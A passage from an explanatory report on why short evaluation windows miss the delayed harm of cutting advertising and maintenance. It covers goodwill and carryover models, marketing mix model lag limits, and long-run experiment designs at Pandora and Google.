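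Among the brands that had been growing, all eight big or medium-sized ones kept growing for a year or two after the advertising stopped, while all ten small ones stopped growing and fell below their earlier sales. The small brands' losses are harder to blame on existing problems because those brands were not visibly failing when the advertising stopped, although their owners may have known of trouble ahead. Comparing a brand with its own past sales can also understate the harm, since a big brand that kept growing might have grown faster with advertising.

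Executives' own accounts give another reason to take the objection seriously. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. They asked what the company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. About 80 percent agreed that it would cut discretionary spending (the question's examples were research, advertising and maintenance), and 55 percent that it would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 percent agreed that it would change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions. Asked separately, 78 percent said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

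In another question, the executives imagined a project that would return 16 percent a year at a company whose capital cost 12 percent, so it was clearly worth doing. The project would also reduce the quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, the executives gave an 80 percent probability that the company would go ahead if it would still meet analysts' forecasts, and a 59 percent probability if losing the 10 cents would make it miss them.

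The answers concern imagined situations, and only about one in ten of the people approached took part. Graham and colleagues also point out that the then-recent Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals may have made companies prefer cutting spending to adjusting the accounts. Or executives may have been more willing to admit to the cuts. Still, people have little reason to invent a habit of damaging their own company. Many executives defended the practice, arguing that investors punish a missed target so severely that a small loss of value costs less.

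If companies cut advertising when results are poor, as these answers suggest, then poor results and advertising cuts will appear together in the records even where the cuts didn't cause the poor results. The survey also helps with making the list. A company can ask its finance department which budgets it trimmed at the end of difficult quarters, because those cuts look painless at the time. It should also choose the program's reviewers carefully, because an executive who would cut maintenance to meet a quarterly target is unlikely to object when a program does the same.

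Experiments avoid the problem of failing brands. In a split-cable test, researchers show different amounts of television advertising to two matched groups of households, so a brand's wider troubles affect both groups. Gelzinis and colleagues report that researchers ran more than 150 such tests of stopping advertising between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, and that just over half showed no significant difference in sales. In the rest, households that saw no advertising bought less on average. In a separate test of Budweiser, sales held steady for a year without advertising, and small declines appeared only after 18 months.

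Gelzinis and colleagues go too far in reading the split-cable results as a 50/50 chance that stopping television advertising will have no effect within a year. A small test can miss a modest loss, and the tests covered only television and mostly large, established US brands. But together with the evidence from brands whose sales had been stable, they suggest that a healthy, well-known brand can often stop advertising for about a year with little visible loss. Anyone reviewing the brand annually could easily take that year as proof that the advertising was unnecessary.

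### Skipped maintenance

Skipping maintenance can be even more tempting, because it saves money and frees time for production. Repenning and Sterman studied this over a decade in more than a dozen cases, in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. They describe output as hours worked multiplied by capability, which is how much each hour produces. Capability is a stock that people build up by maintaining machines, training and removing the causes of defects. It erodes as machines wear and procedures go out of date.

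Suppose a workshop spends a tenth of its hours on maintenance and makes 90 chairs a month. If it stops all maintenance, it has time to make 100, but its output per hour then falls by 2 percent a month. The workshop makes more chairs than before for six months and fewer from the seventh month on. In month 12, its total output since the change falls below what it would have made with maintenance, and each hour of work produces about a fifth less than it used to.

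The numbers are invented, but in simulations of Repenning and Sterman's model, performance also rises at first and then falls below where it began. Repenning and Sterman call the early stretch, when a supervisor enjoys higher output and lower maintenance costs, a "grace period". Investing in maintenance lowers output at first, because people have to shut down working machines to service them, and raises it later.

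The workshop example leaves out a way the loss can speed up. When neglected machines start to break down, managers move mechanics from planned maintenance to repairs. Even less planned work gets done, so more machines break down. Operators who have fallen behind are also less willing to stop a machine for servicing. A single decay rate therefore describes a plant's condition poorly, which is why the table entry is "slow for some months, then faster".

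DuPont seems to have reached this state by 1991, when it compared its plants with the best in the chemical industry. It was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance for each dollar of plant value, yet its plants were running 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Much of the money was paying for breakdowns, including overtime and rushed orders for parts. Anyone who looked only at the maintenance budget would have wrongly concluded that DuPont was maintaining its plants too well.

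Managers who cause such damage may take it as evidence that they were right. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers press staff for six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two hours by taking shorter breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that staff had been slacking, overestimating the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. When capability declines months later, they assume that staff are slacking again. A program that evaluates its cuts by this month's output would make a similar mistake, even with no assumptions about how hard staff work.

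Some companies recovered. DuPont built a simulation of its maintenance system and turned it into a board-game-like exercise for staff to promote planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993 and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that had not. British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, had deteriorated through cost cutting in the 1980s and started a similar programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58, and the number of failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

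A program with a short window would have cancelled the Lima scheme within its first six months. The managers kept going partly because they had learned from the exercise to expect costs to rise first.

This evidence is stronger on how maintenance works than on how much harm a given cut does. Plants weren't randomly assigned to the DuPont programme, and those that joined may have had better managers. At Lima, the company announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, and some experienced employees left, so maintenance wasn't the only thing that changed. In both cases, measurements of the recovery show that preventive work can restore a plant, but the account of how earlier cuts damaged it is a reconstruction.

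The delays vary widely between activities. According to Repenning and Sterman, improvements take a few months to show results in simple processes, such as machine output in a workshop, and several years or more in complex ones, such as product development. They also observe that improvements fade sooner where products and people change quickly. Guesses copied from another company's list could therefore be badly wrong, and a retailer with high staff turnover should expect its training to fade faster than a chemical plant's.

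### Advertising that eBay didn't need

Some spending that looks valuable does very little. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments at eBay that measured what search ads added to the company's business. Returns were a fraction of the usual non-experimental estimates, because people who click on search ads are often about to buy anyway. Ads that appeared when someone searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. Ads on other searches did influence new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on frequent users whose purchases didn't change, so the average return was negative.

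A company that protected every advertising budget would keep paying for such ads. The retailer's list only shows where late damage is possible, so the list alone can't justify keeping an activity. The company needs evidence about each entry before it protects the spending or lets the program cut it.

The eBay result also needs careful reading, because a retailer that cut good brand advertising would find "no measurable short-term benefit" from it in the first months. The two cases differ in whether the advertising builds up a stock that would fade without it. It is hard to name such a stock for ads shown to people who search for "eBay", since they already have eBay in mind and can click the free link if the ad isn't there. The ads that reached new users are different, because a new user might come back for years, and an experiment that counted only early purchases would miss the later ones.

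The result also may not apply to a company whose competitors buy ads on its name. If the furniture retailer stopped bidding on searches for its own name, a rival's ad might take the top position and some of the clicks. But that loss would appear quickly, so even a short trial could detect it.

### Why well-known brands keep advertising

Car insurers in the US spend heavily on advertising although almost everyone has heard of them. Walsh (2026), in *Why Even Well-Known Brands Can’t Stop Advertising*, describes an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Yifan Yang at Stanford that offers an explanation. On a single day, the researchers showed a car insurer's banner ad to 75 percent of more than 325,000 visitors to a popular website, and a public service announcement to the rest. That day, 0.8 percent of the people shown the ad visited the insurer's site, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

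Sahni and Yang then tracked the same people for three months. The effect faded within days but later returned, and in total there were as many extra visits after the first day as on it. A one-day evaluation would therefore have missed half the effect, and someone who checked again a week later might have concluded that the effect had ended.

The ad also reduced visits to rival insurers. Among people who had seen it, these visits didn't change that day but were 11 percent lower the next day. The banner worked better in places where rivals had recently advertised on television. Sahni and Yang think insurers compete for a place in people's memory, so a rival's advertising makes people less likely to think of the insurer, and the insurer's next ad reminds them of it.

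If that is right, the decay rate in the first row of the retailer's table depends partly on its competitors. Goodwill might fade slowly while they advertise little and much faster when one of them starts a large campaign. A retailer that once paused its advertising without harm can't assume that the next pause will be as safe. But the experiment measured website visits rather than sales, and tested one extra ad for one insurer, so it doesn't show what would happen if the insurer stopped advertising for a year. Walsh notes that the results may not hold outside car insurance.

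Other economists also treat advertising as a reminder. In a paper featured in Marginal Revolution's *Ads as cues* (2025), they argue that people buy what they remember enjoying, and test this with US sales and advertising data. They find support for their prediction that ads work better on habitual buyers. This differs from eBay's experience with its frequent users, probably because a television ad reaches people who aren't thinking about the product, whereas a search ad reaches people who are already looking for something. They also find that an ad for one product can affect sales of others. If the retailer stopped advertising sofas, part of the loss might therefore appear in bed sales, where nobody would connect it with the cut.

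For products that people buy rarely, even a serious loss of goodwill takes time to affect sales. UCLA Anderson Review reports that nearly one in six US drivers change their car insurer in a given year. An insurer that became much less attractive would still keep most of its customers for the year, because most of them wouldn't be looking for a new policy. Similarly, someone who bought a sofa last year probably won't need another for some time.

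The retailer should therefore treat "advertising" as several separate activities. Search ads on its own name probably bring no lasting benefit, and a short trial can show whether they are worth the money. Ads on searches such as "buy sofa" may bring in new customers, so the retailer needs to track what those customers buy later. Television stays near the top of the list because its effect on shoppers' memory may take a year or more to appear in sales, and the retailer has no survey that would reveal the loss sooner.

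## Modelling the delay from past records

To decide whether its television advertising is worth keeping, the furniture retailer needs to estimate how much goodwill each dollar adds and how fast goodwill fades. So far it has only guessed at both. Its records of past spending and sales contain some information about them, but much less about slow effects than about fast ones, and the usual software ignores part of this information.

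### The goodwill equation

In 1962 the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow proposed treating advertising as an investment. In their model, spending adds to a stock of goodwill, the stock wears out like a machine, and demand depends on the stock:

dG/dt = a − δ · G

The retailer's goodwill equation is this model in monthly steps, with a decay rate δ of 0.05 and a factor of 0.10 that converts spending into profit.

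Artzrouni and Cassagnard study a version that moves in discrete time steps and note that the stock can also be a person's skills or health. They find that if the time horizon is short, the best plan makes an adjustment in the first period and then lets the stock decay, much as the retailer's program did.

Goodwill doesn't appear in the retailer's accounts, but the equation expresses it entirely in terms of past spending, which does:

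G(t) = 0.10 · [a(t−1) + 0.95 · a(t−2) + 0.95² · a(t−3) + …]

Estimating the model means finding the weights on past spending that best explain sales.

### When the effect arrives

A carryover curve is a set of such weights, one for each week since the spending. The most common curve is geometric carryover, which gives spending s weeks ago a weight of α^s, where α is the share of the effect that survives from one week to the next, or 1 − δ. Software manuals often call α the decay parameter, so a high value means slow decay. The effect is strongest immediately and then fades by the same proportion each week, which suits an advertisement for a weekend sale.

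Some effects take time to build. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Methods for Media Mix Modeling with Carryover and Shape Effects*, use a curve that peaks θ weeks after the spending:

w(s) = α^((s − θ)²)

They attribute carryover to customers who respond slowly, who still have enough of the product at home, or who hear about it from someone who saw the ad. Any of these could delay the peak. For sofas, slow response seems the most likely reason, since people often compare shops for weeks before buying.

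Meridian, Google's free software for marketing models, offers geometric carryover and a "binomial" curve, which falls more gradually and reaches zero just after the longest delay the user allows, L:

w(s) = (1 − s/(L + 1))^(1/α − 1)

Google's *Set the adstock_decay_spec parameter* recommends the binomial curve when a large part of the effect comes in the second half of the allowed period, though neither of Meridian's curves can peak late.

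The table compares the three shapes over 13 weeks, counting the week of the spending as week 0. Each weight is relative to its curve's peak.

| Curve | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 5 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, α = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Binomial, α = 0.5, L = 12 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Late peak, α = 0.8, θ = 5 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

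By the end of week 2, about half of the 13-week effect has occurred under the geometric curve, 40 percent under the binomial curve and 4 percent under the late-peaking curve. Someone who reviewed a late-peaking campaign after three weeks would see almost none of its effect.

The late-peaking curve also falls quickly after its peak, so it describes a delay rather than a long tail. The effect of a television ad that people remember when they move house a year later has both. To model that effect, the retailer could use the goodwill equation but add spending to the stock some weeks after it occurs.

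Sales records are rarely enough to show which curve is right. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (Chen and Lim, 2026) cites a practitioner who found that curves of different shapes fit the same data almost equally well but implied effects that differed several-fold. Asking recent buyers when they first thought of replacing their sofa would help the retailer.

### Thresholds and losses that do not reverse

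The goodwill example assumes that every dollar adds the same amount. Marketing models usually replace this with a curve such as the Hill function, which comes from biochemistry:

response = x^O / (K^O + x^O)

Here x is spending adjusted by the carryover weights, and K is the spending level at which the response reaches half its maximum. If O is 1 or less, each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If O is greater than 1, the curve is S-shaped, so the response is small at low spending, then rises steeply, and finally flattens. Chen and Lim describe the S shape as common in brand campaigns, where awareness has to reach a critical mass.

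Suppose K is $100,000 a month and O is 3. Cutting a steady budget from $100,000 to $50,000 eventually removes 78 percent of the effect. If the retailer had stopped advertising and then tested $25,000 a month, it would recover only 3 percent of the effect it had at $100,000, however long it waited, so a small trial can make worthwhile advertising look useless.

Past records show where a threshold lies only if spending has crossed it. Jin and colleagues show that when K lies outside the range of past spending, two quite different curves can be nearly identical inside that range. For example, a retailer that has always spent between $80,000 and $120,000 a month has no data on what happens when it spends nothing.

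The goodwill equation also assumes that every loss is reversible, because goodwill always climbs back to $200,000 once the retailer restores its budget. But Dekimpe and Hanssens (1996), in *Sustained Spending and Persistent Response*, note that a company that withdraws may find it hard to regain what it gave up, as the carmaker Renault would have if it had tried to return to the American market. They also mention a pet-food manufacturer that kept making unprofitable varieties because it feared losing shelf space for its other products.

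A modeller can add this kind of loss with a rule that changes once the stock falls below a threshold. Suppose local estate agents recommend the retailer to people moving house, but stop permanently if goodwill falls below $100,000. After that, each advertising dollar adds six cents of goodwill instead of ten. Goodwill is $102,700 after 13 months without advertising and $97,500 after 14. If the retailer resumes its full budget after 13 months, goodwill eventually returns to $200,000, but if it waits one more month, goodwill never rises above $120,000.

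A company that has never crossed such a threshold can't estimate it from its own records. It can ask people who know the trade, look at what happened to other brands, and run the model with several values for the threshold to see which cuts would be dangerous.

### How a marketing mix model estimates carryover

A marketing mix model estimates from past records how sales respond to spending on each kind of marketing. The model in Jin and colleagues' paper, which the free package PyMC-Marketing also implements, has this form:

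sales = baseline + effect of each channel + effects of price, season and so on + noise

For each channel, the model uses a carryover curve to take a weighted average of recent spending, applies a response curve to the result, and multiplies by a coefficient for the channel's overall strength. The software searches for the carryover rate α, response curve and strength that together reproduce past sales. A high α fits best if sales fall slowly after a burst of television ads ends, and a low α fits best if they drop back within a week.

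These models are usually Bayesian, so the analyst states in advance which values seem plausible, and the software combines those beliefs, called priors, with the data. In Jin and colleagues' simulations, this worked very well with large data sets, but with small ones the priors strongly influenced the estimates and could bias them. Three years of weekly sales gives only 156 observations, from which the model has to estimate several numbers for every channel.

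To calculate a channel's return, the analyst predicts sales with the actual spending, predicts them again with that channel's spending set to zero for some period, and divides the difference by the money saved. Jin and colleagues also count the difference in sales in the weeks after that period, to include carryover. The resulting average return suits a decision about whether to stop a channel completely, but a decision to trim the budget depends on the return from the last few dollars.

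### What an eight-week limit leaves out

Someone has to choose the maximum delay the model allows. Google's reference page for Meridian gives a default maximum lag of eight periods. With weekly data, an ad in the model can therefore affect sales only in the week it runs and the following eight weeks. Any later effect is set to zero, regardless of what the records contain.

Goodwill that fades by 5 percent a month keeps 98.8 percent of its value from one week to the next. Even if its effect on sales began in the same week as the ad, only about 10 percent of that effect would fall within those nine weeks. The model cannot represent the other $1.80 of the $2.00 lifetime return as an effect of that week's advertising. The limit therefore acts like a short evaluation window, which counts all of the spending but only part of its impact (Hanssens, 2015).

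The remaining effect usually becomes part of the baseline, which managers tend to read as the sales they would get without any marketing. If the retailer has advertised steadily for years, goodwill has been steady too, and the model can't separate the sales it produces from sales to customers who would have come anyway. A manager who sees a large baseline and a small television effect will probably expect to keep nearly all of the sales after cutting television advertising.

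Meridian's settings can also hide the loss after the cut. By default, models that use regional data give every week its own coefficient, which absorbs anything that raises or lowers sales in all regions together. If the retailer stops television advertising everywhere, these coefficients can fall as goodwill fades, and the chart would then show a weakening baseline instead of an effect of the cut.

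The model may still pick up some slow effects by accident. If spending was high for a whole year, it was also high in most nine-week stretches of that year, so the model may attribute sales to recent spending when they came from older spending. But it would then predict that sales settle at a new level within nine weeks of a cut, when they keep falling for years.

Google's *Set the max_lag parameter* acknowledges that effects can last beyond the limit, and Google's advice on carryover curves describes the geometric one as "vulnerable to long-term effect underestimation". But raising the limit makes the model take longer to run, and the data are often insufficient to estimate long delays precisely. Google recommends limits of 2 to 10 periods for geometric carryover and 4 to 20 for binomial. Even a 20-week window would contain only 22 percent of the goodwill effect.

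Monthly data would extend the default to eight months and capture about a third of the $2.00, but would provide only 60 observations in five years. Goodwill is a stock that fades over years, so modelling it directly makes more sense, preferably using awareness surveys as well as sales.

### Testing for effects that never fade

Dekimpe and Hanssens (1995), in *The Persistence of Marketing Effects on Sales*, take an approach that doesn't set a date by which effects must end. They begin by asking whether sales return to their old level after a disturbance. In the simplest version,

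sales(t) = ρ · sales(t−1) + disturbance(t)

If ρ is 0.5, half of any disturbance remains after one month and a quarter after two. If ρ is 1, the disturbance never fades, and sales wander instead of returning to a fixed level. A unit-root test checks whether the records are consistent with a ρ of 1. If they are, the analyst next estimates how much of a typical disturbance is permanent and how far it is related to marketing. The analyst can do this by forecasting sales with and without an unexpected increase in advertising. Any gap that remains between the two forecasts far into the future is the lasting effect.

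Dekimpe and Hanssens applied the method to a chain of home-improvement stores. Print advertising about prices raised sales strongly at first, but little of the gain lasted. Television advertising had a small immediate effect, but much of it persisted. A program that measured sales over a short window would have moved the television money into print.

Permanent effects are at least possible in many markets. In their 1996 paper, Dekimpe and Hanssens counted 419 published models of marketing data. In 227 of them the series wandered without returning to a stable level or trend, while in the other 192 it did return.

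Advertising can be profitable even if a test for permanent effects finds none. Goodwill that fades by 5 percent a month eventually disappears, so the test should come back negative, even though the advertising returns twice its cost. With only a few years of records, it is also hard to tell a ρ of 0.95 from a ρ of 1. The test is evidence about whether effects ever end, so the retailer needs to estimate the decay rate separately.

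A positive result can also mislead because the lasting effect includes the company's own reactions. Many companies set advertising as a percentage of sales, so a successful campaign leads to a bigger budget, which raises sales again. The forecast gap includes this chain, along with competitors' responses. Once a program sets the budget instead, the effect that depended on the old rule may not appear.

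### Where the estimates go wrong

Companies often advertise most when sales already look promising, which can badly distort these models. Heusch (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend*, built a public artificial dataset that reproduces this pattern. The data cover 156 weeks at an imaginary online retailer that spends on shopping ads, social media and television. Budgets rise after a good quarter and before promotions, and television runs in planned bursts. A bidding program also spends more on shopping ads when recent sales are strong. Because Heusch wrote the rules that generate the data, the true effect of every ad is known.

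Heusch (2026), in *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, then fitted a standard marketing mix model to the data. Shopping ads returned 4.20 euros of sales per euro spent, but the model estimated 10.66. It also estimated their weekly carryover at 0.50, when the true figure was 0.20. Heusch gave the model information that no real analyst would have, including the exact state of demand each week, and it still estimated a return of 8.45. One reason is that the bidding program responded to random good weeks, which no measure of underlying demand can capture. When a model overstates the return on a fast channel like shopping ads, slower channels such as television look like a worse use of the money.

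Channel budgets that rise and fall together cause a different error. If the retailer always raises television and search budgets in the same months, its records show roughly what the two achieve together but not how to divide the credit. Chen and Lim varied the correlation between channel budgets in simulations with known returns. They fitted four versions of a model to each data set and checked whether the version that best predicted sales also gave the most accurate estimates of the returns. It did in 33 percent of data sets when budgets were unrelated and in 20 percent when they were closely correlated. Picking a version at random would succeed 25 percent of the time.

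The risk of error is even greater when past spending has varied too little. *Your MMM is Broken* (Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina, 2024) shows that diminishing returns can be hard to distinguish in past data from changes in advertising's effectiveness over time. Suppose the retailer doubles its budget one spring, but the extra sales from advertising rise by only half. It may have reached the point where more ads add little, or that spring's ads may have been weak. The right budget for next spring depends on which explanation is correct. Companies often refit their models on a moving window of recent data, but Dew and colleagues believe this doesn't solve the problem. It can also remove the evidence about the effect of cutting television advertising, once the window contains only months without it.

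Slow effects can also look like a trend. In another of Chen and Lim's simulations, advertising in four channels had carryover, and sales had a slight upward trend. A model without carryover predicted later sales better than one with the correct form, explaining 93 percent of the variation instead of 90, because its trend line could stand in for the accumulated effect of past ads. But its estimated returns were roughly three times the true ones. The model with the correct form came closer but still overstated returns by a factor of two to three.

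This simulation also shows that leaving out carryover can overstate advertising's effect as well as understate it. A channel can look too good if the model credits current spending with sales that something else produced.

Good predictions are weak evidence that a model has the delay right. Across 320 simulated data sets in which all four versions included carryover, the version that predicted best also estimated returns most accurately in only 17.5 percent. When the true effect peaked one or two weeks late and every version assumed geometric carryover, the figure was 27 percent, about what chance would give. It rose to 55 percent when every version left out carryover, but then all of them were wrong. Chen and Lim both work for Measured, a marketing measurement company. The exact percentages depend on how they built the simulations.

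### How much the decay rate matters

In the goodwill example, a dollar of advertising returns 0.10/δ over its lifetime. If the monthly decay rate δ is 10 percent instead of 5, the return falls from $2.00 to $1.00. The advertising then only breaks even, and anyone who discounts future money would stop buying it.

If spending and income have been steady, past records can't be used to work out how fast goodwill fades. Suppose the retailer spends $100,000 a month on brand advertising and earns $500,000 a month before paying for it. If goodwill fades by 5 percent a month, it contributes $200,000 and the baseline contributes $300,000. If it fades by 10 percent, goodwill contributes $100,000 and the baseline $400,000. Both splits add up to $500,000, so both fit the records perfectly.

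Stopping the advertising would eventually reveal which is right, but not soon:

| Months of advertising skipped | Fall in monthly income, 5% decay | Fall in monthly income, 10% decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $28,500 | $27,100 |
| 6 | $53,000 | $46,900 |
| 12 | $91,900 | $71,800 |
| 24 | $141,600 | $92,000 |

After three months, the two cases differ by about $1,400 on a monthly income of more than $470,000, or 0.3 percent. Ordinary variation in furniture sales would easily hide that difference. Even after six months, it is about $6,100.

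An analyst should therefore report the decision across the range of plausible decay rates, not just at the best estimate. If advertising pays at every rate in that range, the exact rate hardly matters. If the range runs from 5 to 10 percent, the records haven't settled whether advertising pays, and the retailer should not let a program cut the budget based on them.

### Recovering a known delay

Before trusting a model, an analyst can check whether it finds a delay known to be in the data. PyMC-Marketing's *MMM Example Notebook* demonstrates this by choosing carryover values, generating artificial sales from them, and checking whether the model recovers those values.

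The furniture retailer could use its own spending history to simulate sales in which goodwill fades by 5 percent a month, with noise and seasonal swings as large as those in its real sales. It would then fit the model to the simulated sales without supplying the decay rate. One success could be luck, so it should repeat this perhaps a hundred times with fresh noise and count how often the results favour keeping the advertising. It should do the same with a decay rate of 20 percent, where each dollar returns only 50 cents, to check that the results don't favour keeping the advertising regardless of its return.

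The artificial budgets must also follow demand as real ones do. Heusch points out that earlier simulators mostly set spending at random or on a fixed schedule, which removes the main difficulty. Heusch's own data are better in this respect, but their carryover ends after six weeks. Testing a model on them therefore can't establish whether it captures goodwill that lasts for years, and the retailer would need to add a stock of goodwill that decays more slowly.

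If the model fails this test, the retailer knows that the records are too short or too uniform, or that the model's settings are wrong. A model with an eight-week limit would fail however many years of data it had. Passing is weaker evidence, because real customers may not behave like the equation that generated the artificial sales.

### Comparing the model with an experiment

An experiment can check the model against real customers' behaviour. In *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, Heusch simulated four tests in which shopping ads stopped for four weeks in one group of regions and continued in another. Season, prices and demand affect both groups alike, so their effects cancel out when the analyst subtracts one group's sales from the other's. How quickly the gap opens after the ads stop, and closes after they resume, indicates how long the ads'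 effect lasts.

Fitting the carryover equation to that gap gave an estimated return of 4.14 (the true value was 4.20) and a weekly carryover of 0.19 (the true value was 0.20). Two tests did almost as well as four, giving an estimated return of 4.31. Real tests would be less accurate, because the simulated regions were perfectly comparable and followed the same equation that Heusch fitted. The ads' effect also faded within weeks, and the table above suggests that a four-week test of slow goodwill would produce very little gap.

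Even rough experiments can help an analyst choose between models. Chen and Lim simulated choosing the model version closest to an experiment's result instead of the version that predicted sales best. This reduced the error in estimated returns by 19 percent when the experiment had a typical error of 25 percent, and by 14 percent when the typical error was 50 percent. At 50 percent, the advantage disappeared if every version left out carryover.

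Two versions of the approach, tested on three years of sales from a consumer goods company, each explained about 78 percent of the variation. The average gap between estimated and experimental returns was 0.26 for one and 0.16 for the other. This is only an illustration, since the same experiments were used to choose the better version and to score it.

Some companies already work this way. *Marketing Mix Modeling in Lemonade* (2025), an account of one company's model, recommends calibrating with the results of past experiments as "ground truth".

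That is risky for delayed effects, because the model and the experiment must count sales over the same period. Suppose the retailer runs a one-month television test, counts sales only until the test ends, and enters the result in the model as television's full return. The model will then reproduce the short-term figure, which will seem more credible because it came from an experiment. Meridian lets users enter a return for a chosen period and defines that return to include later sales from ads that ran during the period, so a figure that leaves out sales after the test's last day would be too low.

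When no experiment is available, Chen and Lim recommend reporting the range of returns across all plausible versions of the model. They tested the version closest to the middle of the range and found it hardly more accurate than the one that predicted best. When every version left out carryover, the middle version's error was 69 percent higher. Agreement among models is not reassuring if they all leave out the same thing, as when a company's models all stop counting effects after eight weeks.

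## Measuring long-run effects by experiment

The furniture retailer's past records fit a decay rate of 5 percent a month as well as one of 10 percent, because its advertising has barely changed. In an experiment, the retailer deliberately changes the advertising for some people or places and not others. Online companies mostly use A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two versions and compare what they do, often for about two weeks. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, which deals with the problem of failing brands. But a test this short can still miss effects that appear later.

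### What a two-week test measures

A two-week test measures how people respond to version B while their habits still come from version A. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) note in *Measuring Long-Term Treatment Effects* that the effects that matter can take months or years to accumulate. If goodwill fades by 5 percent a month, only about 2.5 percent of the eventual loss from an advertising cut has appeared after two weeks, while the company has saved two weeks of spending. Testing on more people doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise figure for the first two weeks.

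Early behaviour can even make a harmful change look like a success. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com home page that replaced the Outlook.com button with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 percent and clicks on the whole page by 4.7 percent, but the increase in button clicks shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected their webmail and were confused when the app opened instead. Microsoft stopped the test early. In another Microsoft test, a bug showed people a blank page, and page views rose sharply because people kept reloading it.

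A novelty effect is a response that wears off, and a primacy effect is one that grows with use. Both are forms of user learning, in which people change their behaviour as they get used to something. The designs below try to measure what people do after they have learned.

### A long test with fixed groups

The simplest design keeps each person in the same group until behaviour stops changing. Pandora, an American internet radio service, did this from June 2014 to April 2016 to find out how advertising affected listening. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*.

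Pandora assigned listeners at random to nine groups, each with 1 percent of its audience, and kept another 10 percent on the normal schedule. The groups had three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each break. Almost 35 million people took part. Advertisers didn't buy every slot, and the test covered only the mobile app, so the differences were smaller than planned. The group with the most ads heard 84 percent more an hour than the group with the fewest.

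Listening changed slowly. At first, a 1 percent increase in advertising reduced hours listened by about 0.02 percent. By the end, the reduction was 0.07 percent, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A test that lasted a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1 percent. Only 18 percent of this loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42 percent came from people listening on fewer days, and 40 percent from people who didn't listen at all that month.

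The study also confirms that past records can mislead. Goli and colleagues analysed the same data without using the random assignment, relying on ordinary differences in how many ads people heard. These methods suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

How long a test needs to run depends on the outcome measured as well as the change tested. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023), in *Personalized Versioning*, analyse a second Pandora experiment, which ran for 18 months in 2016 and 2017 with more than seven million users. As in the first experiment, listening took more than a year to settle, but subscriptions settled in less than six months. A company that watched only subscriptions would have stopped the test too early to see the full loss of listeners.

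### A post-period

A long test measures the total effect of a change, but it doesn't separate what people have learned from how they would have reacted on the first day. Suppose a search engine gets 50 ad clicks per thousand searches from version A and 60 from version B, which shows more ads. After three months, people who see B have learned to ignore some of the ads, which lowers B's clicks by two per thousand. But it is now December, people are shopping, and B's immediate advantage has grown from 10 clicks to 13. The measured gap between the groups has therefore risen from 10 to 11, which hides the loss from learning.

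Google's search advertising team faced this problem in the early 2010s. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found it basically impossible to correct for such shifts with a statistical model, because too many things could change the immediate effect and the learned effects were often much smaller (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). They changed the design of the experiment instead.

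They first added a post-period after the test, when both groups get version A again. Neither group sees the extra ads, so any remaining difference must come from what people learned during the test. In the example, the people who used to see B might click 48 times per thousand searches while the others click 50. Google also ran a pre-period, in which both groups saw A, to check that the groups behaved alike before the test.

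The furniture retailer could do the same with television. After a year without ads in some regions, it could resume them everywhere and keep comparing sales between those regions and the rest. In the goodwill example, the gap would shrink by 5 percent a month, so the retailer could also estimate the decay rate directly from the post-period. The gap starts to close as soon as every region gets the same treatment, so the first weeks matter most for measuring its size.

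The drawback is that a post-period can't begin until the test ends. Google's tests ran for months without giving any intermediate figure for learning.

### Google's daily re-randomised group

To follow learning as it happened, Google added a second group that saw version B. Google identified people by cookies, small files that mark a browser. In the main group, the same cookies got B every day. For the second group, Google drew a new random sample each day from a large pool of cookies that got A almost all the time.

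On any given day, both groups therefore saw B, but one had seen it for weeks and the other was used to A. In the December example, the experienced group would click 61 times per thousand searches and the new group 63. The seasonal rise affects both figures, so the difference of two clicks is the learned effect. Google called this the cookie cookie-day comparison.

Hohnhold and colleagues show results for ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves were close to

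learned effect after t days = L · (1 − e^(−βt))

where L is the final level and β is the speed of learning. The ten changes had different values of L, but a single β described them all reasonably well. Goodwill moves towards its new level along the same kind of curve after a change in advertising. If the curve holds, researchers can stop before the effect levels off and calculate where it is heading. Google's studies usually ran for about three months.

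People learned to ignore ads after bad experiences and to notice them after good ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this learning to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by their relevance and the page they led to. An irrelevant ad could therefore earn money on the day it was shown but reduce clicks on later ads.

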